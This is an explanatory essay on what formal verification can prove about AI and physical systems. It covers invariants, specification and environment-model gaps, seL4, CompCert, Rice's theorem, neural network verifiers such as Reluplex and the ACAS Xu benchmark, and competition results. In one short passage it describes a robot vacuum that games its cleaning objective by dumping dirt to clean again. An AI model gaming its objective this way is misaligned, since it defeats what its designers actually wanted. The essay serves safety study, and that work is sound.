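# What formal verification can settle in AI safety and what needs governance

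## What a proof of correctness consists of

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system satisfies a stated property in every case that a model covers. The system may be a program, a circuit, or a computer that controls something physical, such as a pump or a car. Alan Turing wrote about the idea in the late 1940s, and Robert Floyd, Tony Hoare and Peter Naur developed the first principled methods in the late 1960s. Early proofs were written by hand and covered tiny programs. Proofs about real software are far too long to write by hand, so the field now depends on tools. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes how the aviation industry uses several such tools together on flight software.

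Artificial intelligence is a newer target for formal verification. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) sets the goal of AI systems that are provably correct against mathematical requirements. Part of AI safety fits this goal well. For example, an engineer can prove that the controller of a drug pump never commands more than a set dose. But the proof does not determine what that dose should be, whether the pump's model of the patient is right, how much risk is acceptable, or who is responsible if a patient is harmed.

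### The three inputs

Seshia and colleagues describe formal verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, S; a model of the environment, E; and the property to prove, Φ. The environment model describes mathematically the world in which the property is supposed to hold. The exact statement of the property is called the specification. A verifier, which is a program or proof checker, then decides whether S satisfies Φ in E. People write all three inputs, including the environment model.

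*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the job in nearly the same way. It calls for a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, and takes the AI system as given, however it was produced. The world model corresponds to E and the safety specification to Φ, but the paper requires more of both than a software engineer usually would. The world model should cover every future effect of the AI system that bears on the specification. The specification should encode society's criteria for risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The paper also accepts results weaker than a full proof, such as a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation.

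### A tank that must not overflow

*Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch, Passmore and Platzer, 2014) uses the classical example of a water tank whose controller picks a new flow every ε seconds. If the level is x and the maximum is M, the controller may pick any flow up to (M − x)/ε, because even that flow only just fills the tank by the next decision. The arithmetic is easier to follow for a tank whose valve is either open or shut.

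Suppose this tank overflows at 10 m. The level rises by at most 0.3 m a second when the valve is open and does not rise when it is shut. A controller reads the level once a second. It shuts the valve when the reading is 9.5 m or more and otherwise leaves it open. The controller and its valve are the system. The environment model contains the bound on the inflow and two easily missed assumptions, that the reading equals the true level and that the valve shuts at once. The specification is that the level is always below 10 m.

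The proof relies on an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so that it always holds. It is needed because the tank may run for years, so following the water second by second would never amount to a proof. Here the invariant is that the level is below 9.8 m. To show that every step preserves it, we consider any reading at which it is true. If the level is 9.5 m or more, the valve shuts and the water cannot rise before the next reading. If the level is below 9.5 m, the valve stays open, but a second's inflow adds at most 0.3 m, so the level remains below 9.8 m until the next reading. A tank that starts below 9.8 m therefore never reaches that level, which leaves 20 cm to spare.

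Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, give the general form. Let A be the starting condition, and let α be one round of control followed by one interval of physics. Then J is an inductive invariant for the property Φ if these statements are valid:

- A → J (the invariant holds at the start)
- J → [α]J (if it holds now, it holds after every possible run of α)
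- J → Φ (wherever it holds, the system is safe)

Finding a suitable J is often the hard part. KeYmaera, the prover that Mitsch and colleagues use, may fail to compute an invariant, and the remaining arithmetic can require too much computation to finish in practice.

Engineers have done the same exercise on real equipment. *HyPLC* (2019) describes a water treatment testbed with two tanks, whose levels had to stay between lower and upper thresholds. The researchers translated the controller's code into a mathematical model and added the physics of the water. Their analysis showed that, without bounds on time and flow rates, the system could fail in several ways. For instance, the pump could drain the first tank while keeping the second from running low, or it could make the second overflow. They changed the conditions under which the controller acts, proved the corrected model safe and generated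 new controller code from it.

### Proof, counterexample or no answer

If the engineer had set the valve to shut at 9.8 m, a verifier could have returned a counterexample, which is a particular run that breaks the specification. In one such run, the reading is 9.79 m, the valve stays open, and a second later the level is 10.09 m.

Many verifiers search for such runs, because proving that every case satisfies Φ is the same as showing that no case violates it. The proof succeeds if the tool can establish that there is no violation. *Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification* (Huang, Meyer and Oriol, 2026) gives the example of a short program that should return the largest number in a list, but whose loop stopped one step early and missed the last entry. The solver's first counterexample was a list of 11,800 numbers. The paper's tool reduced this to a list of two, 0 and 1,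 for which the program returns 0. At that size, a programmer can see the mistake.

Sometimes a prover gives no definite answer. Without such a tool, the prover in that example reports only that the program may violate its specification. Huang and colleagues point out that the program may still be correct. The code or the specification may be faulty, the programmer may have left out an intermediate fact that the prover needs, or the problem may be too hard for the prover.

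Better engineering can shrink this undecided area but cannot eliminate it, because Rice's theorem, a result in logic, rules out any tool that decides precisely, for every program, whether it is correct. According to Urban and Miné, a tool can instead ask for human help, handle only some programs, or sacrifice completeness. A complete verifier accepts every system that satisfies the specification, and a sound one rejects every system that violates it. Safety work requires soundness, but soundness alone is worth little, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound. Meyer adds in *Soundness and Completeness* that both terms depend on a human decision about what counts as a violation. If an analyser wrongly labels some working code as unreachable, the error is a false alarm in a style checker, and so a failure of completeness. In a compiler that deletes unreachable code, the same error is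 a failure of soundness, because the compiler removes code the program needs.

The usual way to stay sound is over-approximation, which means reasoning about a set that contains every possible behaviour and perhaps some impossible ones. The tank's inflow bound is already an over-approximation, since the pump may seldom deliver the full 0.3 m a second. If an engineer who was unsure of the pump assumed 0.6 m a second instead, the calculated level would rise from 9.5 m to 10.1 m, and the proof would fail even though the tank never overflows. Seshia and colleagues expect this problem on a large scale with self-driving cars, where a model that allows other road users to do almost anything produces too many spurious bug reports to be useful. Over-approximation can still be precise, however. Astrée, an analyser for safety-critical code, handles programs of a few million lines with very few false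 alarms, according to Urban and Miné.

Four methods do most of the work:

- Model checking explores every state of a finite model; with levels rounded to the centimetre, it could walk through the tank's thousand or so levels one by one.
- Theorem proving derives the property by logical steps, either fully automatically or, as *Application of AI to formal methods* (2024) describes the interactive kind, with a person supplying individual steps.
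- Constraint solving searches for values that satisfy a formula, which may be purely true-or-false (SAT) or may include arithmetic and data structures (SMT).
- Abstract interpretation runs a program on sets of values, such as intervals, and could find the 9.8 m bound unaided by enlarging the interval of possible levels until another second adds nothing to it.

These methods overlap in practice. Model checkers and theorem provers commonly use SAT and SMT solvers internally, as *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) notes.

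### When the sensor reads low

If the tank's sensor reads 0.3 m low, a true level of 9.79 m gives a reading of 9.49 m and the valve stays open. A second later the level would be 10.09 m, which is higher than the walls, so the tank overflows. In the worst case the level would be 10.1 m. The proof is still valid, but its assumption that the reading equals the true level is false. That assumption is part of the environment model, and the verifier could not check it. A valve that took a second to close would cause the same overflow.

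The engineer can repair the proof by including the sensor's error in the model. If the valve shuts at a reading of T, a reading just under T shows only that the level is below T + 0.3 m, and a second later the level may be anywhere below T + 0.6 m. T can therefore be no higher than 9.4 m. But somebody still has to measure the actual sensor to establish that its error never exceeds 0.3 m.

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, distinguishes verification, which checks whether the builder built the system correctly, from validation, which checks whether the builder built the right system. Validation covers the environment model as well as the specification, since either can fail to fit the real world or the real need. Mitsch and Platzer write that a safety proof for a physical system reduces correctness to the question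 "did we build the right model?"

They answer part of that question while the system runs, by checking whether the model could have produced each new measurement. A rise of half a metre between two readings would show that the tank's inflow bound was wrong. The check would miss a sensor that always reads 0.3 m low, because the differences between its readings are correct. To cover such errors, their method needs the model to include a bound on the sensor's uncertainty from the start. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and each step lasts one second, the tank's guarantee falls to about 92% after a day.

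### What testing offers

A test runs the system on chosen inputs and checks the results. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra objected that tests can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. Huang and colleagues read this as an argument for testing, since revealing faults is one of the aims of verification and a failed test proves that the program is incorrect. Testing can also check a proof's assumptions. For example, an operator who lowers a measuring rod into the tank will find the sensor's error in minutes. A proof about a program applies to the running system only if the compiler and the hardware preserve the program's meaning, and some properties, such as performance and fault tolerance, may be hard to state formally.

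Amazon's cloud division combines proof with testing. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, by Brooker and Desai, describes Cedar, a language for writing access permissions. Engineers proved security properties of an implementation in Dafny, a programming language designed for proof, and ran tests comparing its outputs with those of the production version, which is written in Rust. A separate tool checks the logs of running services against the behaviours a formal specification allows. The company also deliberately injects faults, and ran 733 such experiments before its 2024 Prime Day sale.

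Test results also depend on assumptions about the environment, often unstated. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only under the same conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the figure might no longer hold if human drivers got used to such cars and drove more aggressively around them.

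### Governance and the four questions

Somebody chose 10 m as the level that mattered, and somebody judged that the sensor could be trusted. Governance is the rules, institutions and duties that determine what developers must show, who checks it, and who is responsible when it fails. Aviation has well-developed governance. Since a revision in the 2010s, its software standard DO-178C has let manufacturers use formal methods as part of certification, with an emphasis on sound ones. A proof about source code does not count for the compiled program unless the compilation process is also certified. These conditions concern mathematics, but manufacturers must meet them because an authority can refuse to certify the aircraft.

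AI has less of this machinery. The *Singapore Consensus* calls technical solutions necessary but not sufficient for the safety of general-purpose AI, and suggests that even competitors may benefit from sharing carefully defined risk thresholds, the levels of risk at which action is required. Developers can combine proofs and tests in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Some risk will remain even with proofs, tests and safeguards, and whether to accept it is a decision for governance.

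For any particular AI safety problem, four questions help to find where proof stops and governance has to take over.

1. Can anyone write the harm as a property of things the system can measure? For the tank this is easy, because the harm is water over the rim and the sensor measures the level. "Harmful advice" from a chatbot is much harder, since the harm may depend on facts about the user and the world that the chatbot never observes.
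2. Does the environment model cover the conditions that the system meets in use? The tank's model did not, once the sensor drifted. With machine learning the usual worry is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it meets in use.
3. Can engineers prove or enforce the property for the system as built? Enforcement means adding a runtime guard, a small trusted component that checks or limits the output of an untrusted one. If the answers so far are yes, the problem is reducible to correctness: preventing the harm comes down to proving a stated property under assumptions that people can check.
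4. Who chose the property and its thresholds, and who answers for them? For the tank, that means whoever set the limit at 10 m and whoever had the duty to check the sensor.

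## Why a verified system can still be unsafe

A verification theorem has the general form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ", as Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) put it in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Such a theorem can be true of a system that still hurts someone, because the requirements may omit something people care about, or the assumptions may be false where the system runs. The verified program may also rely on a compiler, an operating system and a processor that nobody has verified. For some programs, no verifier will ever find a proof.

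Computer scientists and philosophers argued about these problems from 1979 through the 1980s, when hardly anyone had verified a program of useful size. Most of the evidence came later, and it doesn't completely support either side.

### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, predicted that program verification was bound to fail. Their argument runs as follows:

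1. A proof does not by itself make a theorem credible. Other mathematicians do that, by reading the proof, restating it in their own terms, generalising the result and using it.
2. The formal verification of a program is long and shallow, and nobody will willingly read it.
3. No community can therefore test a verification as mathematicians test a proof.
4. So verification cannot raise anyone's confidence in a program.

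"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" draws its evidence from the history of mathematics. Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. Two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, announced contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but neither could find the other's mistake. The evidence favoured the Americans only after a third group produced a proof that supported their result.

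De Millo and colleagues thought an automatic verifier would not help. A programmer who saw only the word "VERIFIED" would not know the limits within which the program worked, and might remove safety margins that now looked unnecessary. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, had already left out provisions for handling run-time errors because they expected no such errors. De Millo and colleagues also doubted that proofs could keep up with real software, where changing one line can wreck the whole program.

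The journal printed replies that November as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). W. D. Maurer, who worked on verification, observed that people trust compilers even though nobody reads the machine code they produce either. Maurer also argued that a program with n subroutines needs n + 1 proofs, and that a careful change to one part leaves most of the other proofs intact. A verifier would also report the conditions under which its result holds. Leslie Lamport compared an unproved program to a conjecture. De Millo and colleagues answered that there was no objective evidence that verification worked as well as even ad hoc testing.

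In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport complained that *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* had compared a reasonable form of engineering with a form of verification that only its most naive supporters believed in. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2021), the paper still led to less funding for verification, and students were advised to avoid the field.

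The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that only human readers can test a proof. A small proof checker can go through millions of steps that would bore a human reader. People still have to examine the checker and the statement of the theorem, but both are much shorter than the proof, and using the same checker on other problems helps test it.

### seL4 and the price of a proof

In 1979, De Millo and colleagues wrote that nobody had verified a working system. Thirty years later, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported in *seL4* that they had proved that the C code of a complete microkernel does only what an abstract specification allows. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that has full control of the hardware and keeps other programs apart. The proof implies, for example, that the code never crashes or writes past the end of a buffer.

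The project also produced some of the evidence that was missing in 1979. Testing and early use had found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof work found another 144. These figures come from one project and were reported by the people who did the proofs, but the difference is large.

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and a few hundred lines of assembly code were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program on one type of processor, so users no longer had to trust the compiler. But a proof about the kernel does not cover the safety of the applications running on it. If the pump software from the last section ran on seL4, the kernel would protect the software's memory from other programs, but it would also carry out a command for a fatal dose.

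Kleppmann (2025) reports in *Prediction* that verifying the seL4 kernel's 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof in the Isabelle proof assistant. That is about 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for each line of code, although nine of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Kleppmann argues that for most software, bugs were cheaper than proofs, partly because users, not developers, pay for the bugs. AI-written proofs have begun to lower the cost of proving, but only liability rules and similar measures can change who pays for the bugs.

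### Specifications that miss the intention

A kernel's job is unusually easy to state. For other systems, the specification may be the weakest part of the proof. De Millo and colleagues noted that people's requirements are informal while programs are formal, so someone must translate one into the other without a proof that the translation is correct. Maurer agreed, and thought that mistakes in specifications usually outnumber mistakes in programs. For example, a verified program might send a customer a cheque for $0.00 because its specification didn't forbid it.

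*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) gives the example of a programmer who specifies that, given a number C, a program must produce A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves the program correct and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7, but gets 1 and 14, which also satisfy the specification. After the programmer adds that neither answer may be 1, the program can still satisfy the specification by returning −1 and −14.

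The same gap matters more when the system searches for ways to meet its goal, because an optimiser will tend to find a gap that an ordinary program would hit only by accident. Russell and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its container onto the floor, it will keep dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again. No one can verify the specification itself, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "beneficial" to compare it with.

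De Millo and colleagues objected that a match between program and specification is worth something only if people derived the two independently. In practice, engineers revise both until they match. Smith made the same observation and wanted computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency". Maurer replied that even after people agree informally on what users want, somebody must still show that the program does it. Smith accepted that attempts at proof uncover many bugs, because they force people to spell out their assumptions.

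All three positions are compatible. They suggest that someone other than the programmer should review the specification, to restore some of the lost independence. Examples help the reviewer, who can see from 1 × 14 what the formula left out.

### The model between program and world

Smith's main argument concerned the environment model. On 5 October 1960 the American missile-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet attack. The people assessing the threat doubted it, since the system was new and Khrushchev was in New York. The radar had detected the rising moon. Smith used the case to argue that even a proved warning system could have made this mistake:

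1. Designers write both the program and its specification in terms of a model of the world.
2. Any usable model leaves most of the world out.
3. The running system acts on the world itself, including whatever the model omits.
4. A correctness proof compares the program with the specification, so it stays inside the model.
5. A system with such a proof can therefore do the wrong thing in the world.

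Traffic lights are a milder example. Many detect vehicles by their metal, and a bicycle may contain too little to trigger the signal. Smith added that simulation does not remove the difficulty, because a simulator is built from the same kind of model. Only using a system where it is meant to operate tests how well the model fits the world, and a missile-defence system could never be tested that way safely. Smith suggested, among other things, that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down.

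The logician Jon Barwise replied in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (Barwise, 1989) that all applied mathematics works through models. He argued that a theorem about a model applies to the world to the extent that the model fits, and the evidence for the fit is usually experimental. Engineers accept this when they calculate the load on a bridge. Models of computers are better than most, because people built the machines and know how they work. But Barwise thought a computer's surroundings were much harder to model, especially the users, whose beliefs, desires and physical abilities may all matter.

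So the disagreement is about how well somebody can model a particular environment. An engineer can measure the few relevant quantities in a water tank, but an early-warning radar must deal with anything that appears in the sky. Designers can add the moon, or a sensor that reads low, to the model once someone has thought of it, but no procedure lists the things that nobody has thought of. Designers can also fail to account for a familiar danger, as when the flight software of the Boeing 737 MAX acted on a single faulty sensor.

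### Whether a physical machine can be proved correct

The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program Verification* (Fetzer, 1988), arguing that the trouble starts with the computer, before the outside world comes into it. Three critics, Bevier, Smith and Young (not the Smith of the moonrise), summarised the argument in a letter. According to Barwise, Fetzer accepted their summary, provided that its opening premise described what supporters of verification believed:

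1. Program verification aims to guarantee mathematically how a program will perform.
2. This is possible for an algorithm, which is an abstract object, but not for a program that a machine can execute. A computer is a physical system, and our knowledge of physical systems is always uncertain.
3. The search for guarantees that cannot exist gains little and may do a lot of damage.

Bevier and the other two critics replied that supporters of verification wanted highly accurate predictions, not mathematical certainty about hardware. A physical AND gate does not always behave like its Boolean function, but anyone who denied a useful relation between them would also have to give up physical science. Dobson and Randell, whom the journal's editor asked to put the dispute in perspective, blamed supporters for overselling their methods and Fetzer for treating a proof as an explanation of why a program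 works, when it is only evidence that certain kinds of error are absent.

Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gives a much shorter refutation of the claim that real programs cannot be verified. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", any program meets it and the proof takes one step, so verification of real programs is possible. The argument is logically sound, but a specification that requires nothing of the program gives no protection to a hospital's patients.

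Fetzer was right that no proof guarantees the behaviour of a chip. But how much proofs help depends on where failures come from, so this limit alone does not show that they help little. If most failures came from faulty transistors, verifying software would hardly help. Two later studies looked at where the bugs in verified systems were.

### Where the bugs were

The first study, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), tested compilers, which translate source code into machine code. One was CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its main translation steps preserve the meaning of the program. Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote a tool, Csmith, that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler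 was wrong.

Over three years, researchers testing compilers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers. A few were in the verified compiler CompCert. Some of these were in its front end, which the proof did not cover at the time. Others came from its description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction, so CompCert could produce code that the next tool in the chain rejected. About six CPU-years of testing found no case of wrong code from the verified middle of CompCert, the part where the other compilers had many of their bugs.

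In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested the code of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that run across several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results.

| Where the bug lay | Number |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, files and other software | 11 |
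| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

The proof for Chapar, a data store, assumed that the network never delivered a message twice, so duplicate packets could break the store's consistency guarantee. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to execute a repeated request only once, so code that executed it twice could have passed verification. One fault in the verification tools was more alarming because it could make a crash of the prover look like a successful proof.

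These were three research systems, and the search that found 16 bugs may have missed others. But the CompCert results fit the same pattern. The proofs seem to have worked where they applied, and the faults were concentrated at the boundaries of what they covered. An inspector with limited time should therefore start with the interfaces and the list of assumptions. A certificate that records only that a system is "formally verified" omits the information the inspector most needs.

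### What no verifier can decide

Everything so far has assumed that someone can obtain a proof. Rice's theorem limits this by ruling out a perfect correctness checker. The theorem applies to any property of what programs do, rather than how their code is written, that some programs have and others lack.

If a checker could decide whether any given program ever commands a dose above 5 units, we could also use it to decide whether any program Q that does not touch the pump ever finishes. We would give the checker the program "run Q to the end, then command 6 units", which breaks the limit exactly when Q finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide whether any given program finishes, so no such checker can exist.

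The theorem rules out a procedure that takes any program, always stops and always answers correctly, but it does not prevent anyone from proving a particular program safe. Maurer made this point in 1979, after De Millo and colleagues cited a result that a computer able to decide certain simple formulas of up to a thousand bits would have to fill the observable universe. Maurer argued that being unable to prove every correct program correct is no reason to think we cannot prove any.

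Engineers also choose which programs to write. They can ban loops without a fixed bound, or require programmers to supply an invariant with the code so that the tool only has to check it. The theorem does not apply to a controller with fixed memory, because it has finitely many states. Searching all those states may still take far too long.

A runtime guard avoids the problem most directly. Suppose a component checks every command from a program Q and replaces any dose above 5 units with 5. The combined system never commands more than 5 units, whatever Q does, so the proof does not need to examine Q. But the proof does not show that the patient will ever get enough of the drug. Designing for proof works best for limits of this kind, and much less well for showing that a complicated system does its job.

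*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) claims a broader limit. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, and a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity. Hasan encodes one interaction with an AI system as a string containing the input, the output and the policy. According to the theorem, if a fixed verifier never proves a falsehood and a computer can list its proofs, then for every sufficiently large n it cannot prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy, and K(x) > n".

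To prove this, suppose the verifier could prove such statements for arbitrarily large n. We could then write a program that lists the verifier's proofs, stops at the first proof of such a statement for a given n, and prints the x in that statement. The program consists of a fixed part of length c and the number n, which takes about log n bits. So K(x) is at most about c + log n. For large n this is less than n, which contradicts the statement the verifier proved.

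Hasan's theorem rules out proving that an interaction is both compliant and above a given complexity. The obstacle is proving the complexity, because Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a formal system cannot prove that any particular string has complexity above a certain limit. The theorem does not support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above a given complexity, since compliance alone may be trivial to prove. If a policy caps a car's speed at 50 km/h and the car chooses 40, the verifier only has to compare two numbers, even if the record is highly complex because its camera image is pure noise. More generally, whenever a computer can check compliance by a calculation that always ends, an ordinary formal system can prove every case of compliance by writing out the calculation.

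A proof about a controller can also cover all its interactions at once. The invariant for the water tank holds for every sequence of inflows within the bound, including irregular sequences that have no short description. Hasan recommends attaching a separate proof to each output, which is often sensible. But a fixed verifier would still have to check those proofs, so if the broad conclusion were right, this remedy would fail too.

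A logical limit is more relevant to AI systems that rewrite themselves. Russell and colleagues point out that a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove in the obvious way that a similar system is accurate, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that it would then be inconsistent. An AI system trying to prove that its equally powerful successor is trustworthy could run into this obstacle. A fixed guard outside both systems would avoid it, but only for the properties that the guard can enforce.

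## Checking a neural network against a stated property

A basic neural network has no loops. It takes a list of numbers, passes them through a fixed number of layers and returns another list, so it always finishes. Rice's theorem is therefore no obstacle. For the most common kind of network, a verifier can in principle answer every question of the type described below, but doing so can take a long time.

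Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant, and usually applies a simple function to the total. Verification research mostly deals with the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The weights come from training on examples, not from a programmer, and someone who reads them learns almost nothing about what the network will do.

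The verifier checks a statement of the form "for every input in region D, the output satisfies constraint P". The network is the system S, the region D belongs to the environment model, and P is the specification. D is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input, and P is usually a set of linear inequalities, such as an upper limit on the output of a drug-dosing network. As when checking other programs, the verifier returns a proof, a counterexample or no answer.

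### Bounding the output

The following network is small enough to check by hand. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1.

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose y must never fall below −0.5. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes lower and upper limits for each value in the network, layer by layer. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The lowest y consistent with these limits is 0 − 1 = −1. Since this is below −0.5, the method does not prove the property.

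The intervals do not refute the property either, because the output range they give is an over-approximation. For y to reach −1, h₁ would have to be 0 while h₂ was 1. But h₁ is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and then h₂ is also 0. Interval analysis misses this dependence between h₁ and h₂ because it bounds each unit separately.

Linear bound propagation keeps some of the connection by bounding each unit with a linear expression in the inputs. Here x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂. For h₂, let z = x₁ − x₂. Between z = −1 and z = 1, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), so h₂ is at most (z + 1)/2. Substituting both expressions gives:

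y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5

The right-hand side is lowest when both inputs are 0, where it equals −0.5. That is just enough to prove the property, but not enough to prove that y is at least −0.4, which is also true.

To do better, we can split the problem according to the sign of x₁ − x₂:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂, so y = 2x₂.
- If x₁ < x₂, then h₂ = 0, so y = x₁ + x₂.

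Neither expression can be negative, so y is at least 0 everywhere. The split works here because it is combined with the linear expressions. It would have failed with plain intervals, because in the first case h₁ could still be anything from 0 to 2 and h₂ anything from 0 to 1.

Branch and bound applies the same idea to larger networks. The verifier computes bounds for the whole region. If they don't show whether the property holds, it splits the problem in two, either by halving the range of an input or by treating a ReLU unit's positive and negative cases separately, and then bounds each part. It keeps splitting the unproved parts until it has proved them all, finds a real violation, or runs out of time.

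### Why no known method is always fast

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a stated property is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, and it is NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. No known algorithm solves an NP-complete problem quickly in every case.

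The argument turns a logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and asks whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause true. In a slightly simplified form, the construction is:

1. Represent true as 1 and false as 0, so that "not c" becomes 1 − c.
2. For a clause with the terms p, q and r, compute 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r). The result is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is.
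3. Add up the results. With n clauses, the total is n only if every clause is true.
4. Rule out fractional inputs. For each input x, compute ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x), which is the distance of x from ½, and require it to equal ½. Only 0 and 1 qualify.

A verifier that could always tell quickly whether the total can reach n would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

Katz and colleagues used a looser condition in the last step, which an input of one half also satisfied. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired the construction and corrected the proof that the problem is in NP. In their version, the proposed solution specifies which ReLU units are in their positive range. Once those are fixed, the network is linear, and a computer can quickly check whether a violating input exists. They also showed that the problem remains hard with one hidden layer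 and a single output.

Verification gets harder as more units can switch, because each one can double the number of cases. In the worked example only h₂ could switch, so there were two cases. With 300 such units there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Practical verifiers therefore depend on good bounds, which often show that a unit never switches within the region.

### The collision-avoidance networks

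Katz and colleagues tried their method on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system stored its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers had found that 45 small networks, taking up less than 3 MB, could replace the table. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. It scores five options, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the system advises the one with the lowest score. The 45 networks cover every combination of the five possible pieces of previous advice and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

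Earlier certification work had tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still give wrong outputs for inputs that were not tested. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties with exact numbers. The first applies when another aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the system's own aircraft is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. The score for "clear of conflict" must then be at most 1,500. The third property requires that the network never select "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching.

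The Reluplex solver extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It represents each ReLU unit by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It then repairs the violations one by one, and splits a unit into its two cases only after five repairs. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough for improved bounds to determine which case applied to each of the others.

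The first property held on 41 networks, after about 110 hours of computing in total, and the solver ran out of time on the other four. The third and fourth held on all 42 networks tested. Of the six properties tested on a single network, four held, one timed out, and one failed. The failure matched a fault already seen in simulation, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

The second property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the other aircraft is distant and slow. It failed on 35 of 36 networks. Katz and colleagues report that this was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. That judgement may well be right, but people made it after seeing the result, and a verifier could not have made it.

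Each of the ten properties restricts a single piece of advice, so none of them rules out a collision, which depends on a sequence of advice and on how both aircraft move. Katz and colleagues left the question of collisions for later work.

The networks are now a standard benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the current version, which checks the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. That makes 186 instances, each with a 116-second limit. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186, finding that the property holds in 139 and fails in 47. One of them, PyRAT, took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 instances.

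### What the best verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP has taken place every year since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported eight teams and 16 main benchmarks. A year later the organisers ranked 13 tools on 24 main benchmarks, with 3,373 instances in total. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one cost 150, and "unknown" scored nothing. The organisers then scaled the scores so that every benchmark counted equally. The top six in 2026 were:

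| Tool | Score | Instances solved | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 (94%) | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 (92%) | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 (79%) | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 (78%) | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 (59%) | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 (53%) | 1 |

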